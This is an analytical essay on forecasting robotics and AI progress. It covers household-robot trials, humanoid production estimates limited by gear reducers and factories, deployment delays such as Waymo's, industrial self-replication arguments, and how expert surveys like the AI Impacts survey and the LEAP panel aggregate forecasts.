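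Laundry is a poor test of the disagreement. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who pointed out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force, no sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimeters. So Memo's success is compatible with Brooks's argument. Holson proposed harder challenges, including handling a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and using a key. Physical Intelligence has since shown a robot unlocking a door, but it took about five times as long as a person and had probably trained on the locks it opened.

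According to Epoch AI, the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. If the claim is accurate and the work is profitable, Brooks's estimate of ten years was far too long, at least for one repeated factory job.

Some companies have also started to collect the data Brooks says is missing. Sunday's gloves contain sensors, and Sunday says that its earlier model's sensitivity to force lets Memo hold two wine glasses in one hand without breaking them. This supports Brooks's view that robots need more than cameras, but it undermines his timetable if the sensors turn out to be cheap and their data easy to learn from.

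Brooks and Levine could also both be right. Brooks doubts that humanoid robots will match human hands, while Levine predicted a robot of any shape that could run a house. Two-fingered grippers may be enough for most chores. Their views would conflict on chores where the robot can't see what it's handling, such as fastening a button from behind or finding a sock at the bottom of a full washing machine.

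### Bodies or control software

Teleoperation can show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a skilled person can do a chore by steering the robot, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. Physical Intelligence used π0.7 to fold T-shirts with an industrial arm for which it had no folding data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization flaws included* reports that this matched experienced operators on their first try with that arm. Since the software did as well as people, some of the remaining failures may come from the arm itself, or from the operators' lack of practice with it.

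The test is less clear when operators fail, because most of them can't feel what the robot touches and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. They could fail because the robot's hand is clumsy or because they lack touch feedback, and better software alone would fix neither problem.

Whether a robot's body will last is a separate question, and the home trials hardly test it. Memo folded for about 72 hours in total, which is less than four hours per home. A motor that wears out after 40 hours, like the one in the earlier example, could easily have lasted that long.

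Walking robots can also fall on people. Brooks explains that today's humanoids keep their balance by putting energy into stiff, heavy legs, which can swing out forcefully if the robot falls anyway. Larger robots are much more dangerous. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so its fall releases about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

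Wheels avoid most of this danger. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have them, and Memo already does. But a robot on ordinary wheels can't climb stairs, so it can't reach part of many houses. Software was probably the main obstacle to folding clothes on one floor, and companies have nearly overcome it, but the robot's body still matters a great deal for climbing stairs and for work that depends on touch.

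### What would give robotics a trend line

Progress on robots is hard to plot because nearly everything changes between one test and the next. METR can rerun an old language model whenever it revises its tasks, but an old robot may be broken or dismantled. Each new robot trial also takes minutes and often requires a person to reset the room. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, complained to Business Insider that viewers usually can't tell how many attempts a video took. He also said that companies use different robots, rooms and objects, so their results can't be compared directly.

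Simulated tests avoid these problems. Any developer can run the same test, such as RoboCasa365, on which Xiaomi's model scored 57.6% and the previous best was 46.6%. But simulations are least accurate at modelling friction and contact, which is where real robots tend to fail.

Sunday proposes a standard called a Solve, under which a company would state how well its robot performs, what range of homes and objects the claim covers, and how much extra data or help each new home requires. This would make claims much easier to interpret. The standard wouldn't produce a trend line by itself, because each company could still choose its own chore, and the only Solve so far is one that Sunday awarded to itself.

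A trend line would need an independent tester with a fixed list of chores. The tester would choose the homes and objects after developers had handed over their robots, allow no training on site, and repeat the test every year. Cleaning services that use robots might provide similar data sooner. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to clean customers' homes. Such a company would quickly learn how often its robots need human help.

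The most useful single measure would be the average number of chores a robot completes before a person has to step in. This would be roughly the robot equivalent of the time horizon for software. A robot that fails at 5% of its chores completes about 20 for each failure. A robot that does five chores a day and needs help only once in six months completes about 900. Getting from 20 to 900 takes 5.5 doublings, which is five and a half years if the number doubles every year and less than two if it doubles every four months. Nobody has measured that doubling time, and no robot has yet reached one failure in 20 across the full range of household chores.

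## Estimating the time from a working robot to millions of them

The date when a robot first works and the date when robots do much of the world's physical work need separate forecasts. A household robot that needed help once in 900 chores would suit most families, but if only a thousand existed, nearly everyone would still do their own housework. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, calls building a prototype, designing for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance "entirely separate challenges".

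### How many robots companies make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the output of five kinds of robot for Epoch AI.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
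| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids have the fastest growth, but their trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection and security. But even useful robots can scale slowly. Robotic arms have done useful work for decades, and their output still takes eight years to double.

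The trend in humanoid output continued into 2026. If output doubles every six months, it should reach 64,000 for the year, with about 21,000 in the first half. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in that half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of over 22,000 and 19,100 from two other firms.

Chinese industry groups claim more. One says that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, and 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a figure of over 40,000 from the head of an industry body. The counts may differ partly because of what each includes as a humanoid. Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled robots from its own production total of about 18,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).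 The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference equal to only six months of growth on this trend.

### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly jumped, because we can't predict from sales to laboratories and trade shows how fast companies would build a robot that could replace a worker.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after |
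|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |

In the cases judged most comparable, the annual growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. This range excludes rubber, whose growth sped up much more, and drones, whose growth sped up less.

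They then imagined that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By then, humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year, and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. Three years of growth at the faster rates would bring output to between 10 million and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The top of that range looks too high. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years requires 5.3-fold growth every year, which is faster than any case in the table. Robot makers might attract more money than wartime factories did, but a government at war can increase production by ordering a car company to build tanks.

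### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also examined what building the robots would require, because past surges don't show what would run out first. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a robot factory could take six to nine months in China if money were unlimited, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant would take six to ten months.

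Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. The floor space figure is a rough guess based on RoboFab, a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year that currently makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assumed that RoboFab could reach 60% of its target, which would give it about the same output per square foot as a car plant.

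The supply of precision reducers is the tightest limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The one in the study uses six of the planetary type, which suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if nobody else bought any. The supply of another type, common in elbows, sets the same limit.

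Most other parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple. The limit would then fall to about 170,000 humanoids a year. So if Brooks is right that robots need near-human dexterity, they will be harder to mass-produce as well as to train.

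Companies can expand the supply of reducers because making them requires far less precision than making computer chips, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, when it would be enough for about 2 million humanoids a year. After a surge in demand, output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million a year.

### Why the trend gives so many more robots

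If the number of humanoid robots made each year keeps doubling every six months, it will grow from 16,000 in 2025 to about 16 million in 2030 (16,000 × 2^10). After studying the constraints, Denain and Rivière call only 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable", even if demand surges at the end of 2027. They think 5 million to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

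Part of the gap comes from comparing a straightforward projection with a deliberately cautious figure. The projection is only about two to three times the numbers they find plausible. Small differences in growth rate also compound over five years. Output would reach 3 million if it doubled every eight months and 1.5 million if it doubled every nine.

The time needed to build factories explains most of the difference from the wartime comparison. If companies spend 2028 building factories, they have only two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. In two years at the wartime rates, production would grow from 200,000 robots a year to between about 2.7 million and 5.6 million, instead of 10 million to 30 million.

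The trend also comes from a period when humanoid makers could buy all the parts they wanted. In 2025 they needed about 96,000 planetary reducers, or 3% of the world's output. After five more doublings, in about 2028, they would need all of it. From then on they could grow only as fast as their suppliers, unless they redesigned the robots. The six-month trend is therefore a reasonable guide only up to a few hundred thousand humanoids a year.

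All these projections for 2030 also depend on demand. If robots still can't do most manual work at the end of 2027, companies may have no reason to build even a million.

### Self-driving cars and delivery robots

Brooks thinks people greatly underestimate how long deployment takes. In August 2026 he set out four time scales. The first is laboratory research, for which he allows ten to twenty years. The second is hype, which can take a technology from obscurity to advertisements on buses within months. The third is the time from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, which he puts at 20 years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware. The fourth is the time a technology takes to reshape the economy. He says this has always taken more than 50 years of large-scale use.

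Brooks's main example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk about one that drove on a freeway near Munich. In 2007 a race run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, made the idea seem practical, and in 2012 Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. On his latest trip, the car failed to drop him at his house, even after he had spent over 20 minutes with customer support.

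Most of those 39 years came before the technology worked. Lee says ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so deployment has taken about six years so far. A forecaster who added 39 years to the date when a household robot first works would count the development time twice.

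An older example in Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* has the same problem. In 1985 Brooks and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse invented a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognizes a place it has already visited. The method took about thirty years to become practical, because hundreds of researchers had to improve it and computing had to get cheaper. That delay is a reason to doubt early demonstrations, but it is weak evidence of how fast a finished product spreads.

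Waymo's six years are still a serious warning that robots could spread slowly even after they work. Waymo fits its equipment to ordinary cars, and the world makes over 60 million cars a year, so a shortage of vehicles can't explain why it has so few. It had to win regulators' approval, earn passengers' trust and organize support city by city. Denain and Rivière's limits on factories and gears don't account for any of this. A household robot might avoid some of it, since folding laundry at home doesn't require a permit, but its maker would still have to repair robots in thousands of towns.

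In about 2020, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that each delivery earned too little.

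Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agrees that robot bodies are good enough, we should extrapolate production as forecasters do for solar panels. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said we can't infer from this whether the robots will be cheap to repair. He expects going from a working humanoid to 100 million or a billion of them to take 10 to 20 years.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose output reaches 3 million robots a year three years after the first working robot, as in the upper part of Denain and Rivière's cautious range, and then keeps doubling at a steady rate. If no robots wear out, the totals grow as follows.

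| Time for output to double | Years until 100 million robots exist | Years until a billion exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 11 |
| 2 years | 10 | 17 |
| 3 years, the average for today's kinds of robot | 12 | 22 |

### Robots that build robots

People who expect a much faster build-up start with how profitable a capable robot would be. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so investors would outbid almost everyone else for the machinery and workers to build more.

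That figure depends on the robot working as fast as a person. A robot that works at a fifth of that speed for 12 hours a day would take about 14 months to pay for itself, not counting repairs. It could still be a good investment, but demand would grow more slowly.

Capable robots could also help build more robots. Denain and Rivière left this out because it matters only after companies have deployed many robots. Binder, of Coefficient Giving, asked how fast the economy could grow once AI and robots do all the work, with no other new technology. Binder's calculation uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Making robots takes machine tools, which take steel, which takes electricity and more machines, so the growth rate depends on how fast the whole network of industries can reproduce itself.

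Binder found that an economy with a robot workforce could double about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and new factories are useless without workers to staff them. If people consumed half of the robot economy's output, it would double in about 20 months. Construction delays would also slow growth, though Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that robots could cut the time to build a factory to between three and six months.

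These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of mines, factories and robots. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is more than Denain and Rivière find plausible. But Binder's model of this transition has only 71 broad industries, so it wouldn't capture a shortage of a single part, such as a reducer.

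Chips could also run short. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that leading-edge chip production is too complex to expand quickly, however much companies spend, and might limit growth after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the machinery a growing economy needs, and that companies can make up for long waits by building more capacity. Building more capacity helps only if companies order it early enough.

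Carl Shulman, co-author of the paper on how hard intelligence was to evolve, described an even faster build-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. It begins once AI is far better than people at engineering and management:

1. AI directs human workers through phones and headsets, so that untrained people can do skilled factory work.
2. The car industry switches to making robots, as it switched to weapons in the Second World War. It handles enough material for a billion human-sized robots a year.
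3. In less than a year, the robots can do more physical work than all human arms and legs.
4. The robots build more factories and robots, and their number doubles every few months.

The estimate of a billion robots a year is right by weight, since sixty million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each. But making a billion of the humanoids in Denain and Rivière's study each year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Shulman expects AI to find designs that avoid such problems, but nobody can test that yet.

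Doubling so quickly is also expensive. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If it has to recover that cost in one year, the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. Shulman expects savings from mass production, better technology and no longer paying wages to roughly offset this increase.

### From bacteria to factories

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman also uses living things as evidence that machines could multiply even faster. Some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day, and a fruit fly can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. He argues that today's economy is far from the physical limit, and suggests that the supply of solar power could eventually double in about a month.

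| What doubles | Doubling time | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| A fully automated economy using today's methods | About a year | Binder |
| Robots and their factories, with advanced AI | A few months | Shulman |
| Solar power, with much better technology | About a month | Shulman |
| Cyanobacteria in ideal conditions | A day | Shulman |

Binder notes that the one-year figure agrees with earlier work, including research that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in 2025 for the research organization Forethought.

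The fastest bacteria are the weakest evidence, as Shulman points out, because they need someone to supply plenty of food. They are like a robot factory that gets finished motors, chips and reducers from other companies. Such a factory can copy itself quickly for as long as those companies can supply the parts, which is also why humanoid output can double every six months today.

Bacteria also stop multiplying when the food runs out. A single cell that kept dividing every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth within two days.

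Cyanobacteria are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals. They have no supply chain, since their materials are in the surrounding water and every step happens inside one cell. A robot's copper may come from one continent and its chips from another. If its parts pass through eight stages in a row and wait a week at each, the robot takes at least eight weeks to make, however fast the machines are.

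Size matters too. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine machines, most of them only proposed, and fitted this formula, with time in seconds and mass in kilograms:

time to copy itself = 1.78 × 10^7 × mass^(1/4)

It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium, 1.6 years for something that weighs 70 kilograms and 56 years for a 100,000-tonne factory. A forecast that used fruit flies as the model for industry would therefore predict much faster growth than one that used large animals.

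Factories don't follow this formula closely. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in under six months, and Freitas and Merkle thought a modern industrial park could probably copy itself in months to a year. They pointed out that the time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how much it must make from raw materials. A simple robot that assembled a copy of itself from LEGO was unusually fast for its size. Factories are quick partly because, like the LEGO robot, they start from parts someone else has made.

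In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder tested the comparison with organisms more directly by designing a solar power system to copy itself as fast as possible. Its panels would last one year instead of 25, so they would need much less material. A system that sends power 1,000 kilometers and stores some for the night would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it. After adding the factories and up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain, Binder found that such systems could double in ten days to a month.

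That result supports Shulman's estimate for energy, although some of the technology isn't yet available at scale. The result doesn't extend to robots. Binder thinks robots and chips could slow growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. Binder also rejects algae as a model for industry. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold a large, stable shape or carry energy over long distances.

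Like Cotra, one reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggested building with living tissue, which would avoid long supply chains. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days, and an insect's body rebuilds itself when a larva turns into an adult. Masses of small creatures might similarly merge into large biological robots that would then build ordinary factories, though nobody knows how to do this.

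How much the growth rate matters depends on how many robots the forecast is about. Going from 16,000 robots a year to 16 billion takes 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one doubling a year and less than two years at one a month. But the first seven or eight doublings, up to about 3 million a year, would depend mainly on human workers and existing suppliers. Even if machines could eventually multiply as fast as algae, the supply of factories and gears would limit how soon the first few million could be built.

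## Using surveys of experts and forecasters

Estimates of robot production start from a year when a capable robot exists. Forecasters can't get that year from production data. They can't extrapolate it from a trend either, because nobody has measured one for household robots. They therefore often ask many informed people and combine their answers. The resulting date depends on what the respondents believe and on how the researchers worded the question and combined the answers.

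### From answers to a date

The largest survey of this kind, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asks about each milestone in two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone happening to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that it will happen within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then combine all the curves into one.

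The choice of curve has little effect on the combined forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that one respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski then tried curves that match all three points exactly, and the combined result barely changed.

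The way researchers combine the curves can matter much more. Suppose three people forecast the same event:

| Chance that it happens by | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| 2040 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 2050 | 100% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 85% | 25% | 70% | 85% |

The average of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's probabilities reaches 50% in 2050. Their individual 50% dates are 2030, 2060 and, say, 2200, so the median date is 2060, ten years later than the date from averaging.

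Averaging the years themselves would give 2097, and if Cleo answered "never," there would be no average. Real surveys have this problem. The 2023 survey asked some people how many years it would be until AI had a 50% chance of being able to do every task. Their median answer was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

The average also makes the group look more uncertain than the median does. Ana's forecast raises the average to nearly 20% by 2030, and Cleo's limits it to 70% in 2100. The median is lower at first and higher later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he compared. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities, but he had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

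Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to very small probabilities. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%. The ordinary average is about 5% in both cases. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can outweigh all the others.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

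In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got 2,778 responses (15%). The 2022 survey covered two conferences and got 738 responses (17%).

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that AI can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
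| 50% chance that AI can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that AI can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that AI can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In both cases the machines must work without help, and do better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts, whose researchers lead the survey, published a reanalysis in December 2024 and a guide to its methods in October 2025, but by then had published no answers newer than those from 2023. Those answers predate reasoning models and most of the growth in METR's time horizons.

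The median forecast for when AI will be able to do every task moved earlier by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, when ChatGPT came out. But respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey.

The survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results depend heavily on who replied. Researchers who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey underrepresents people who might have seen unreleased models. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would match people at everything, which suggests that most weren't enthusiasts or campaigners. That makes the sample less biased, but it also means that most answers are quick opinions on a question the respondents had rarely studied.

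### Every task, but not every occupation

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was long in three surveys: 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the two questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations".

Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last that AI could replace. People who have just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date. The most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many respondents therefore named work close to their own, and AI has since progressed fastest in programming and mathematics.

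Asking for years instead of probabilities also changed the answer. People who gave years put the 50% date for every task at about 2040, compared with about 2057 for people who gave probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to the two versions, so the wording must have caused most of this 17-year gap, which is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Their answers were nearly a million times lower when the question also gave the odds of some other rare events.

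Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of the same question. Giving them equal weight, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers quoting the 20% and 80% dates to quoting the 50% date, because the experts disagreed so much. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

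Combining the questions is a reasonable way to avoid picking the more convenient date, but it can't show which version of the question people understood correctly. If the questions about particular jobs led people to give dates that were too late, 2073 is too late as well.

Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The forecasts for occupations are also harder to summarize. One large group of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%. When Adamczewski averaged the probabilities, as the original researchers did, the chance didn't reach 80% until 2843.

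### Laundry, LEGO, wiring and a race

The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, four of which need a robot. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023 the respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
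|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Within ten years | Robots are fast enough |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | Within ten years | Reliable, but too slow |
| Build any LEGO set from the instructions, without specialized hardware | Within ten years | Probably not met |
| Wire a new house after a one-sentence instruction | More than ten years away | Not met |

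Robots reached the running milestone suddenly. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, writes that only six of the 21 robots finished the Beijing race in 2025. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), all six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. On April 19, 2026, a robot called Flash navigated by itself and won the next race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20.

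At its average pace, Flash would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. In August a humanoid robot also beat Usain Bolt's 100 m record of 9.58 seconds, finishing in 9.39, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Within days another run took 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

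Robots are further behind at folding laundry. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm, writes that a Physical Intelligence model folds laundry with "human-level dexterity," but the milestone also requires human speed. In July, Sunday's Memo robot needed over two minutes per garment, while a store employee can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute. A well-funded laboratory might be able to close that gap within a year. If so, the milestone would already count as met, even without a demonstration.

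For LEGO, the best evidence is indirect. In Epoch AI's February review, robots still failed about half the time at a set of hard tasks such as inserting small objects. For house wiring, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that commercial robots can already lay bricks and frame houses, but that every new task requires a huge amount of training data. An electrician also has to pull floppy cable through spaces that differ from house to house.

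The respondents expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO before winning the race, but robots outran people while still slow with their hands. None of the six conferences and journals specializes in robotics, so many of these forecasts probably came from people who had never worked with a robot.

They were further off about mathematics, which is closer to their own field. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could regularly prove publishable theorems. That would put the theorems in 2043 at the earliest, but AI was proving major theorems by 2026.

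### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, called LEAP, which has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the questions will have a clear answer within a few years, so the institute can compare the groups' accuracy.

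In the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and gave their dates on the assumption that it does.

Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the 50% date in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

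Experts also disagree a great deal, which the median doesn't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across the early questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A single expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

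The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and just below the experts'. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about eight hours, as METR's November results suggest, AI reached an eight-hour horizon about four years before the experts' median date and two years before the superforecasters'.

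The experts' answers also don't fit together well. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend but is slower than its figures for recent models. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027. Reaching eight hours only in mid-2030 would mean a doubling about every 21 months. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered each question without checking that their answers were consistent.

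The institute's early survey waves also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. A single result can't show that 60% was too low, but together with the time horizons it suggests that the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics and programming.

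Panelists have revised their views only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute's AGI dates don't cover robotics, which it asked about in a separate survey wave.

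### When 23% is not a 23% chance

One of the panel's first questions described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as if it were the chance of the scenario happening.

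The difference is easy to miss, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share of votes is then:

0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20% = 34%

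This is the best answer under the panel's scoring rule, which penalizes squared error. If the rule penalized absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely result. Neither answer equals the 23% chance the expert believes in.

The same formula, used in reverse, implies that an expert with these views of the panel who answered 23% would see only a 5% chance of rapid progress. But the question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it as a question about probability. For anyone who read it that way, an answer of 23% would mean a 23% chance, and nobody can now tell how many people did.

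The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that a vote can be counted in 2030, while people may never agree on how fast progress really was. It also argued that the panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member, and that the mistake didn't affect its main findings. titotal accepts that these points have some force and would keep a question that can be scored, but would first ask people directly how likely they think each scenario is.

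Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also complained that the survey offered nothing slower than its "slow" scenario, in which household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. The institute replied that people were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That makes the answers usable, but a reader can't tell whether a vote for "slow" means robots that load dishwashers or almost no progress. Calling the scenario slow may also lead people to think of it as the minimum they should expect.

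The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of this problem because it asks for a probability, though still the probability of a vote.

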